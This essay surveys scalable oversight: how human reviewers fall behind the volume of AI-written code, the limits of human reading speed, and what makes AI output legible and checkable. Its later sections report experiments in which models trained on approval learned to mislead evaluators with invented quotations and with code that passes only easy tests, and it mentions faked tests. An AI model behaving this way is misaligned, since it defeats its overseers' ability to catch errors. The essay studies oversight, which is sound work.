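# Making the Output of Advanced AI Readable and Checkable by People

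## The problem of reading and checking what advanced AI produces

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write software, mathematics and long analyses faster than people can read them. Someone still has to decide whether to use the result. That person might be an engineer approving a change to a program or an official about to act on a forecast. Since about 2016, AI safety researchers have studied how such a person can tell, in the time they have, whether the result is correct. Ordinary software firms have faced this problem on a large scale only since 2025.

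People have a large amount of code to check, whether or not it is useful. At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the model writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's codebase, and engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to the company's account in Fortune (2026). GitHub, the site where most of the world's software is built, received about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Lines and commits are a poor measure of useful work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find that big gains in writing code have turned only partly into software that people release and use, and they attribute the gap to human bottlenecks later in the process.

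### How a judgement becomes behaviour

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation, using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first fit the parameters to an enormous body of existing text. At that stage the model can continue a document plausibly, but a plausible continuation may not answer a question correctly, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the algorithm's only information about what the developers wanted. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* describes such a score as a training signal, a way to evaluate how well the system is doing.

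For some tasks, a program can supply the score by running code against tests or comparing the answer to a sum with the known answer. Much other work can't be scored this way, partly because, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, users have only an implicit understanding of what they want. Most people can recognise a good summary but could not write down a formula for one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed learning the reward from interaction with the user. In the form that became standard, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and developers train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The second model then scores more of the first model's answers than any staff could.

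The score ultimately depends on a judgement, so mistakes in that judgement pass into the training. If raters approve a fluent wrong answer, the algorithm makes fluent wrong answers more common, just as it would with right ones. A false acceptance, meaning a wrong output that the checker passes as right, can therefore do harm twice, because somebody relies on the output and the model becomes more likely to produce others like it. *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, states that people can give feedback only while they can still evaluate the output.

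*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk by the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2024), gives some experimental evidence on what happens past that limit. Leike described work from his time at OpenAI in which a small model stood in for the human judge and labelled the training data for a larger model. The larger model did noticeably better than the small one on a range of language tasks, but improved very little on predicting which answers people prefer, the task that matters for scoring. Leike took this as some evidence that human feedback will stop working well once models overtake their raters. He also said that people differ from small models, so the argument is by analogy.

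### Two definitions of scalable oversight

The name for this problem, scalable oversight, goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper's running example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designers may know that they want a user to be happy with the office after looking it over for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long checking every training attempt. Training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can pass that check by covering up the mess. The paper describes scalable oversight as the problem of getting safe behaviour from a system when its designers can evaluate what they want but find it impractical to do so often. It suggests combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones, and learning when the quick ones are reliable.

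Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used "scalable oversight" for the supervision of AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Unlike the 2016 judge, who is competent but has too little time, a person supervising these systems may lack the skill to evaluate the work at all, even with more time. A usable definition has to cover both cases, so scalable oversight here means methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot judge well, or fast enough, without help.

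### Too hard, or too much

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what there is to evaluate as sources of trouble. Discussions of oversight often treat them as one problem, but a remedy for one can be useless against the other. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the same reader unlimited time. If the reader would then judge correctly, the obstacle was volume; otherwise it was difficulty. A firm can solve some volume problems by hiring more reviewers, but fifty extra reviewers who do not know the mathematics add nothing to the review of a proof.

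The experiment by Bowman and colleagues included one group that lacked knowledge and another that lacked time. The first group answered specialist exam questions with no time limit. The second had five minutes for each question about short stories of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. All the questions were multiple choice with four options. Unaided, people got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. In published results, readers without the time limit get about 94% of the story questions right, so most of the shortfall on the stories came from the time limit.

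Bowman and colleagues then gave both groups an unreliable chat assistant, and accuracy rose to 75% and 77%, higher than the assistant's accuracy alone. For the stories, people asked the assistant for a quotation and looked it up in the text. For the exam questions, they had no text to check, so they cross-examined the assistant, for instance by asking about each answer option in a separate conversation. Participants sometimes accepted confident-sounding false claims because they knew too little to catch them. The numbers come from only eight people, after the researchers excluded two who had done unusually well without help, so they are more useful as an illustration of the distinction than as a measurement of it.

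In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the 2016 and 2022 definitions and argue that volume is in danger of overwhelming human oversight long before AI systems produce work beyond expert understanding. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. They are proposing a new kind of audit, so they have a reason to stress the gap, but reports from software work support their argument. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a company that sells AI code review, in which 45% named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

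When reviewers have too much to check, work may wait in a queue instead of being approved unread. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a working paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton in which reviewers responded to the extra code by taking longer to review it, with no significant change in bug reports.

The two obstacles also overlap, so they are harder to separate in practice than in the thought experiment with unlimited time. Every line of a large program may be simple, but a fault may still lie in how one line interacts with another several thousand lines away. To find it, a reader has to keep in mind both lines and whatever connects them, and beyond some size of program nobody can.

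### Producer, message, reader, verdict

We can call the route from an AI system's output to a person's verdict a channel. It has four parts. The producer is the AI system that did the work. The message is what reaches the person, which may be the work itself, a summary, test results, or a mixture of these. The reader is the person who has to judge the work, together with their knowledge, tools, available time and any help from other AI systems. The verdict is the decision to accept or reject the work.

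People easily forget that a message describing a piece of work is separate from the work itself. An engineer who approves a code change after reading only its description has judged the description. Whether that judgment also holds for the code depends on how closely the description matches it, and the same producer usually wrote both.

People's verdicts also shape the AI that produces the work when developers use those verdicts as a training score. Training then favours whatever output these readers accept in the time they have. They usually accept correct work, but also work whose faults lie where they seldom look. This can happen without any intention to deceive, just as the cleaning robot can leave a mess under the rug without one.

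### Ten thousand lines and one hour

Suppose an AI system delivers a 10,000-line change to a company's software, with a two-page report on what it did and why. One competent reviewer who knows the software has an hour to approve or reject the change.

Ten thousand lines of code is not an unusual amount. DT Next's *The big bang* describes a financial services company that went from 25,000 lines a month to 250,000 after it adopted an AI coding tool, and ended up with a million lines waiting for review. This is only an anecdote from the head of a security start-up, but at that rate the company would produce 10,000 lines in less than one working day.

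A reviewer with an hour to read 10,000 lines of code has about a third of a second per line. The two-page report has perhaps 1,000 words, which would take three to six minutes at the reading pace Bowman and colleagues assume for their stories. The reviewer can finish the report with most of the hour left, but that isn't nearly enough time to read the code.

At the end, the reviewer knows at least what the report claims. Some claims are easy to confirm. If the report states that no part of the program still uses a certain old function, the reviewer can check this in a minute with a text search. A claim that the change leaves everything else working as before is much harder to confirm, because doing so could require reading nearly the whole program.

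They can also learn something from a sample. If a 10,000-line change contains one bad line and the reviewer carefully reads 500 lines chosen at random, the chance that the bad line is among them is one in twenty, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. Sampling is much better at detecting widespread faults. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that, in their proposed audits, 17 random picks have a 99% chance of including at least one faulty item if a quarter of the items are faulty, and that it takes 90 picks if one item in twenty is faulty. A sample can therefore show that the work is generally careless, but it provides very little evidence about whether there is a single security hole, which may be the only thing that matters.

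The reviewer can also run the tests to learn whether the program behaves properly in the cases they cover. If the AI system wrote those tests as part of the same change, the reviewer has to check them too. Bodkin and colleagues list unfinished implementations and faked tests among the things researchers are less likely to notice when they are not following what the AI produces.

A second AI system helps a reviewer more in rejecting a bad change than in approving a good one. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) uses nearly the same example. People are poor at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but if another model points to a particular line and gives an input on which it fails, a person can confirm the bug fairly quickly. Leike sees this as an instance of a general principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it, though he grants that there are exceptions. One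 confirmed bug is enough to reject the change. But even when every reported bug has been confirmed and fixed, the second model may have missed others, as Leike acknowledges. After an hour, the reviewer will therefore hardly ever be certain that the change is good, and approving it will partly depend on trusting its producer.

The question is whether the message can be adapted so that the reviewer's hour is enough. That hour is hard to extend and competent reviewers are scarce, but an AI system can easily produce explanations, proofs, tests and summaries in almost any form. The hour is enough if the reviewer accepts the change when it is right and catches it when it is wrong, even if the accompanying text is skilfully persuasive. A report that makes the reviewer confident is worthless if a report on a faulty change would have made them just as confident.

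Researchers have tried several ways to make AI output easier to check. The most obvious is to shorten or reorder it, which risks losing something important. With formal proof, a program checks each step and a person reads only the statement of what the proof establishes. Developers can also train a model to write for a weaker checker, in the hope that people will find the result easier to judge too; Leike describes an early attempt. Decomposition splits one large judgement into many small ones that a person can manage, as in the iterated amplification that OpenAI proposed. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge; *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a recent version, meant for tasks too complex for people to verify directly. People can also read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Any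 of these methods might produce output that only looks easier to check, so they need to be tested. Leike suggests planting a flaw in some responses, randomly giving readers either a flawed or an unaltered one, and seeing whether they can find what is wrong.

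## How much a person can read and check

A person can read a fairly fixed amount in an hour. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimates that people silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 14,300 words an hour. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites the per-minute figure in its review of how language affects human perception and thought. Checking the same words takes longer, by an amount that depends on the material and the reader. Human throughput, the amount a person can read or check in a given time, is therefore lower for checking than for reading, and the checking rate limits how much AI output people can approve with good reason.

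### Ten bits per second

Neuroscientists compare very different mental tasks by measuring how much information a person handles in each. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each further question doubles the number of possibilities you can tell apart, so picking one item out of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits. Twenty well-chosen questions can single out one item among about a million. When some outcomes are more likely than others, an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a nearly certain one carries almost none. An information rate is the average number of bits per item (a letter, a playing card) multiplied by the number of items a person handles per second.

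Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements from most of a century and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their first example is an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second if a word has five characters. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.8 bits, and the typist would be handling nearly 48 bits per second. But English is so predictable that a reader can usually complete a long word from its first half. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a character of English carries only about one bit once the reader knows the text before it. At ten characters a second, the typist is therefore handling about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when they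 have to copy random characters.

Because the fingers might be the slow part, Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. These are the best performances in the world, and an ordinary person would take in information more slowly.

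### Why the estimates differ

The rates that Zheng and Meister collected run from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so "about 10" is an order of magnitude. A selection from their table:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
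| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Much of the difference between 39 bits per second for speaking and 13 for listening comes from how much context each calculation includes. Christophe Coupé and colleagues, who calculated the speaking figure, treated each syllable as predictable only from the one before it. A listener can predict far more from the whole conversation, so each syllable gives them less new information. Zheng and Meister calculated the listening figure from a comfortable lecturing speed of 160 words a minute and Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, which takes a long stretch of earlier text into account. In 2024, Claire Bergey and Simon DeDeo also found a rate of about 13 bits per second for ordinary conversation, using language models to estimate how predictable each word was in context.

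The reading figure is just as sensitive to assumptions. At 238 words a minute and one bit per character, a reader takes in about 20 bits per second, which is below the range in the table. The tasks also set different standards of success, since a card memoriser has to get every card right, while a reader can go through a page at full speed and retain little of it.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object to 10 bits per second as a figure for the whole brain because it leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control of the body, such as the constant small corrections that keep a person upright. Their objection is serious for claims about the whole brain, but it matters less for code review, because this kind of control doesn't help a reviewer find bugs.

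A brain-computer interface, a device that exchanges signals directly with the nervous system, would probably not raise the limit. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second, far more than a person can use. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which suggests that their hands don't limit their speed either. A faster connection to or from the brain would not speed up the slow processing in between, although it could help someone whose injury prevents them from speaking or typing.

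### Why checking takes longer

Nobody can convert 10 bits per second into a reviewing speed, because a verdict of "accept" or "reject" carries at most one bit, and nearly all the work is in deciding which verdict is right.

People read quickly by predicting what comes next, but this also makes them poor checkers, because a reader who expects a certain word may see it whether or not it is there. Fluent text takes about as long to read with a mistake in it as without one. To find the mistake, the reader has to compare the text with something else, such as the rest of the program, the source of a quotation, or their own attempt at the calculation. In code review, reviewers first have to work out what the change is for. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty.

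In a 2006 study of code review at Cisco, SmartBear, a company that sells review software, advised reviewers to stay below about 500 lines an hour because they missed many more defects when they went faster. At that speed, the 10,000-line change whose reviewer had one hour would need 20 hours. If a line of code contains five to ten words, reading the change at the pace of ordinary prose would take between three and a half and seven hours. By this rough comparison, checking takes about three to six times as long as reading.

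The person who submits a change can make it easier or harder to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about reviewing code written by AI. They distinguish between whether a change is correct and whether it is reviewable. A correct change can still be hard to review if nobody has explained the reason for it or shown how they tested it. Respondents did not reject code merely because AI had written it. They decided whether to spend time on it by looking for a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the routine automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the explaining and testing that the submitter skipped.

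### One agent and its readers

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, writes 50 tokens a second. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models produce. If we take each token to be three-quarters of an English word, the agent writes 50 × 0.75 × 60 = 2,250 words a minute, about as much as nine people can read in that time.

Those nine people would have to read without a break, and the agent doesn't need to stop at night. Reading everything it wrote in a full week of 168 hours would take about 40 people, each reading for 40 hours. But few people spend that long reading each week. In a large survey of developers described below, the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on code review. At that rate, reading the agent's output would take all the reviewing time of between 160 and 265 people, even if they read it at the pace of prose and didn't check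 it.

The budget overstates the load in two ways. A working agent spends part of its time waiting for programs to run, and much of the text it writes is scratch work that nobody has to approve. But firms run many agents at once, which increases the load.

### A company that doubled its output

No company hires 200 readers for each agent, so something else has to change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this change in the records of a mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged, or accepted into the program.

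The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company at once, such as a holiday or the target itself. It cannot remove all the effects of developers choosing for themselves when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

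The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues' main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

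The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times what it had been, but the number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of pull requests on which human reviewers commented also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without any comment held steady at about half. The median reviewer continued to write comments in about three reviews a month and approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

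The total grew so fast that these percentages understate both how much people reviewed and how much they missed. If the percentages and totals refer to the same months, people were reviewing about 2.4 times as many pull requests at the end as at the beginning, and the number that no person reviewed had risen about ninefold.

He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work skip human review, since its reviewers had not become faster. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. When people reviewed AI-written changes, the time from the first human review to merging was about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

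It is unclear whether the lost review did any damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that such measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, and a security hole can go unnoticed for far longer than two weeks. Much of the lost review may not have been catching many faults anyway. The figures on review are also weaker evidence than the estimate of output, because they come from a simple before-and-after comparison at one company, which was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it.

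### Open-source projects and the AI companies

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their reviews, which allows a wider count. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 repositories (project archives) from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, which is a minimum because many developers leave none. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code (183% more).

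Across these projects, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears if every contributor counts equally, so it probably reflects the habits of a few very active contributors.

The real drop in human review was among accounts that submit changes in bulk. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts with at least 300 merged pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but the rate later fell below 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell to about 40%. The researchers picked the accounts by volume and did not require evidence of AI use, so the result concerns automation in general.

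Review comments became sparser almost everywhere. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as in early 2024, and 46% as many on the rest. The amount of code had nearly tripled, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over more lines. That would match the company He and colleagues studied, where the median reviewer still left comments in three reviews a month. The comparison is loose, because the code growth figure is a median over regular contributors, while the comment rates pool all pull requests. Another, more encouraging explanation is that AI tools now remove the small faults that used to attract comments.

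Some projects have started to protect their reviewers with rules. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. About three-quarters of those policies require a human to be involved.

Outsiders cannot make this kind of count inside the leading AI companies, so the evidence there consists of remarks by staff. Bodkin and colleagues collected several, including Daniel Selsam's admission that he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. Roon described the change as recent: "i think even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". An Anthropic employee spoke of days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These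 few remarks can't show how common it is for staff not to read the code, but they come from people who work where AI writes the largest share of it.

### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads. One interviewee said of hurried code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". The researchers then surveyed 2,590 other developers at the company in July and August 2026. Among those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Oversized pull requests had become more frequent according to 60% of respondents and less frequent according to 13%. Asked how often they reviewed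 less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often.

Only 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it, and those unhappy about reviewing may have been more likely to respond. Among respondents, 47% said that pull requests with inadequate descriptions had become rarer, and 20% said they had become more common. Yet 49% said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. This is probably because AI tools write the descriptions as well as the code. A clear description is therefore no longer reasonably good evidence that somebody understood the change.

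AI help with reviewing has not solved the problem of volume at this company. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI for review. In the part of the survey about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who did not. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools. If so, the correlation does not mean that AI review makes it harder to keep up, but it also does not support the hope that AI review alone will let people keep up.

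### A model in which checking limits growth

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model built around this bottleneck. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the model, machine output counts as useful only if people can afford to verify it, whereas economists often assume that when machines produce more, the economy gains accordingly.

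The simplest version lines up all the tasks in an economy from i = 0, the easiest to automate, to i = 1, the hardest. Every task has two costs:

- cost to automate = i / K
- cost to verify = w × t / S

K is computing power together with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on, w is the wage, S is the experience of the people who check the work, and t is how long a mistake takes to come to light. A programming tool reports a misspelt command in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to be recognised. Firms automate a task when the cost of automating it is below the wage, and they can afford to check it when the cost of checking is below a fixed budget, B.

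Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI agents can do cheaply enough, minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents can do half of all tasks and people can afford to check 40%. The gap is 0.1. If agents become able to do every task but people can still check only 40%, the gap grows to 0.6. Firms would still have a reason to automate the 60% that people can't afford to check, because automating it is cheap.

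The gap is an imperfect measure of danger. It shrinks with each task that people can check but agents can't yet do, so it can be negative even while some automated work goes unchecked. Catalini and colleagues therefore also track the verifiable share, which is the share of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check. They write the harm from unchecked work as (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L, where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the verifiable share, and τ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the agents' aims match what people want. If τ were 1, unchecked work would cause no harm.

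Two other things reduce people's ability to check AI output over time. People gain and keep experience through routine work or deliberate practice, so a firm that automates its junior jobs will later have fewer people who can judge the output. A firm can also use AI to check AI, which makes verification seem cheaper, but if both systems have the same blind spots, the firm will become more confident in results that are no more accurate.

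Catalini and colleagues do not fit the model to data, so the model gives no estimate of how large the gap is now or how quickly it will grow. The company in He and colleagues' study fits the first part of the account, since its volume of pull requests roughly tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by only half. The company shows no sign of the harm that the model predicts, although in the model that harm appears only after the delay t.

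The central result also depends heavily on the assumption that computing power, K, lowers the cost of automating a task but has no direct effect on the cost of verifying it. Under that assumption, adding more computing power widens the gap until agents can do everything. Catalini and colleagues allow for tools that shorten t and for training that raises S, but they treat these as separate investments and do not estimate what either could achieve. If an AI system supplied, with each piece of work, something that let a person spot a mistake in minutes instead of months, it would lower the costs of both automation and verification, and more computing power could then narrow the gap.

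## Readable, checkable, understood and faithful

Whether the text an AI system supplies with its work makes that work cheaper to verify depends on four properties:

- Output is readable if its intended reader can take it in at an ordinary pace and say afterwards what it claims.
- It is checkable if whoever judges it accepts correct versions and rejects incorrect ones, including versions written to deceive.
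- A reader has understood it if they can say why it is right and work out what would change if one of its assumptions were false.
- It is faithful if it matches what it reports on. A summary is faithful to a document if it keeps the document's content. An explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning if it gives the steps that actually led to the answer.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define checkability formally. They start from a prover, the system that produces an answer with its supporting argument, and a verifier, the person, model or program that accepts or rejects it. Let x be a problem and π(x) the solution that prover π gives to it. Write correct(x, z) = 1 if solution z reaches the right answer to x, and 0 otherwise. Write v(x, z) = 1 if the verifier accepts z, and 0 if it rejects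 it. Finally, let H be the family of all provers of the same kind as π, with the same size, design and training methods. The two conditions are:

- Completeness: for every x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in H and every x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness in this form means that the prover always answers correctly and the verifier always accepts its answers. The requirement on the verifier can also be used separately, to mean that it accepts correct outputs. Soundness means that no prover in the family can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer, even if the prover's developers trained it to cheat. Either requirement on the verifier is trivial without the other, because a verifier can accept every correct answer by accepting everything, or avoid accepting wrong answers by rejecting everything.

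You can't tell whether an output is checkable by examining that output alone. Checkability also depends on soundness, which is whether the same verifier would reject convincing wrong answers, including ones nobody has written yet.

No person or neural network meets these conditions perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues use looser ones. The prover has to be right with high probability. The verifier has to accept most of the prover's correct solutions and reject most wrong solutions from provers given a limited amount of training in deception. These wrong solutions should resemble honest ones, because a verifier that catches only obvious nonsense could still miss a small error that ruins the conclusion.

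### Which reader, how much time, how much deception

Output is legible if a given reader, in a given time, accepts it when it is correct and spots the errors when it is wrong. Legibility is therefore checkability by a particular person. A mathematician might be able to check a page of algebra in five minutes that an official could not check in a whole afternoon. In the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, people had 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school mathematics problem, so we can't tell from the results how the same people would have done with ten minutes, or with harder mathematics.

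Legibility also depends on how much effort has gone into deceiving the reader. A report format that exposes honest mistakes may not expose mistakes that a system has learned to hide. Kirchner and colleagues trained provers to fool small verifier models and counted the training steps each attack needed to succeed. Attacks on larger verifiers needed more steps. A claim that reviewers catch nine errors in ten is hard to interpret unless we know where the errors came from and how much training went into hiding them.

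Explainability is a different goal from legibility. An explanation describes how a model reached its output, even a wrong one, while legible output lets a reader judge whether it is right, regardless of how the model reached it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) mentions an AI system that diagnoses lung cancer from scans and justifies a diagnosis by highlighting something outside the lung. A doctor would learn that the system's reasoning is faulty, but would still have to examine the scan from the beginning to find out whether the patient has cancer.

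### Cases where the properties separate

A fluent wrong argument is readable but may not be checkable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) describes an experiment in which a model answered a question about moving funds to open-access journals and supported its answer with invented quotations giving figures for the gains to national economies. The person judging the answer agreed with it and mentioned the statistics as a reason. That person could probably have repeated the argument accurately, but could not have understood why the answer was right, because it was wrong. A reader in this position easily mistakes following an argument for understanding the subject.

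Computers can produce correct formal proofs that a program can check but that nobody finds readable or understands. Correctness alone does not make output readable, checkable, understood or faithful. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to answer correctly, it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People judging them under the 45-second limit became slower and less accurate.

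An explanation can also be clear and useful without describing how the system reached its answer. Suppose someone guesses that 391 is not a prime number because it looks like one they have seen before, and then finds that 17 × 23 = 391. The multiplication is not a faithful account of their reasoning, because it played no part in the guess, but it still proves the answer in a few seconds. The two factors are a certificate, which is extra material that makes an answer easier to check than to find. Fok and Weld cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people often solve problems by quick intuition and justify the answer afterwards.

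Finally, a record can be completely accurate but useless to a reader. A large linear model makes a prediction by multiplying each input by a number, called a weight, and adding up the results. A complete list of the weights is faithful to how the model reached its prediction, but Fok and Weld point out that nobody could realistically use the list to verify the prediction. Working through it would confirm only that the arithmetic was correct, and the prediction might still be false.

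Fok and Weld conclude that checkability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. Faithfulness becomes more important when someone has to decide whether to trust the same system again, because a faithful explanation may reveal a tendency that will cause problems later. The faithfulness of a model's written reasoning is a separate empirical question.

### Why soundness matters most

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right. A reviewer accepts 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. That makes 855 right outputs and 40 wrong ones, so 855 / 895 = 95.5% of the accepted outputs are right.

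Now suppose the system becomes more persuasive but no more accurate, and the reviewer passes 80% of the wrong outputs. The reviewer then accepts 855 right outputs and 80 wrong ones, so 855 / 935 = 91.4% of the accepted outputs are right. Without review, 90% would be right, so the improvement from review has fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 1.4.

Meanwhile, the reviewer's approval rate has risen from 89.5% to 93.5%. A manager who tracks approvals would see this as an improvement, and a training process that rewards approvals would score it as one.

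The general rule is easiest to see in odds, the number of right outputs for each wrong one:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of right outputs accepted / share of wrong outputs accepted)

Before review, the odds that an output is right are 9 to 1. Among accepted outputs, the odds rise to about 21 to 1 with the first reviewer and about 11 to 1 with the second. Doubling the share of wrong outputs accepted halves the odds. If the system is right only half the time, as it may be on difficult work, the same change in persuasiveness lowers the share of accepted outputs that are right from 70% to 54%.

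Failures of completeness have less effect on the accuracy of accepted outputs. If the first reviewer passed only 80% of the right outputs, and still passed 40% of the wrong ones, 94.7% of the accepted outputs would be right. The firm would have to redo or re-examine another 135 correct outputs, but it would notice that expense, whereas nobody notices a false acceptance until the error does some damage. Rejecting a correct output can also do harm, as when a doctor rejects correct advice about an urgent treatment. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people rely on conversational AI, warns that rejecting correct AI advice can be as harmful as accepting wrong advice.

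### What happens when models train on approval

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research finding that people tend to judge a text true if it is easy to process. Models trained on human approval could learn to exploit this tendency, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues was the first prominent test of whether they do.

Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its training score came from a model of human preferences, which had two versions, one built for this task and one from general ratings of chatbots. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and its score depended on the program passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

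People then judged outputs from before and after this training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs from after training, but the models had hardly become more accurate. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% for questions with the task-specific score, from 47% to 70% for questions with the general score, and from 30% to 48% for programs.

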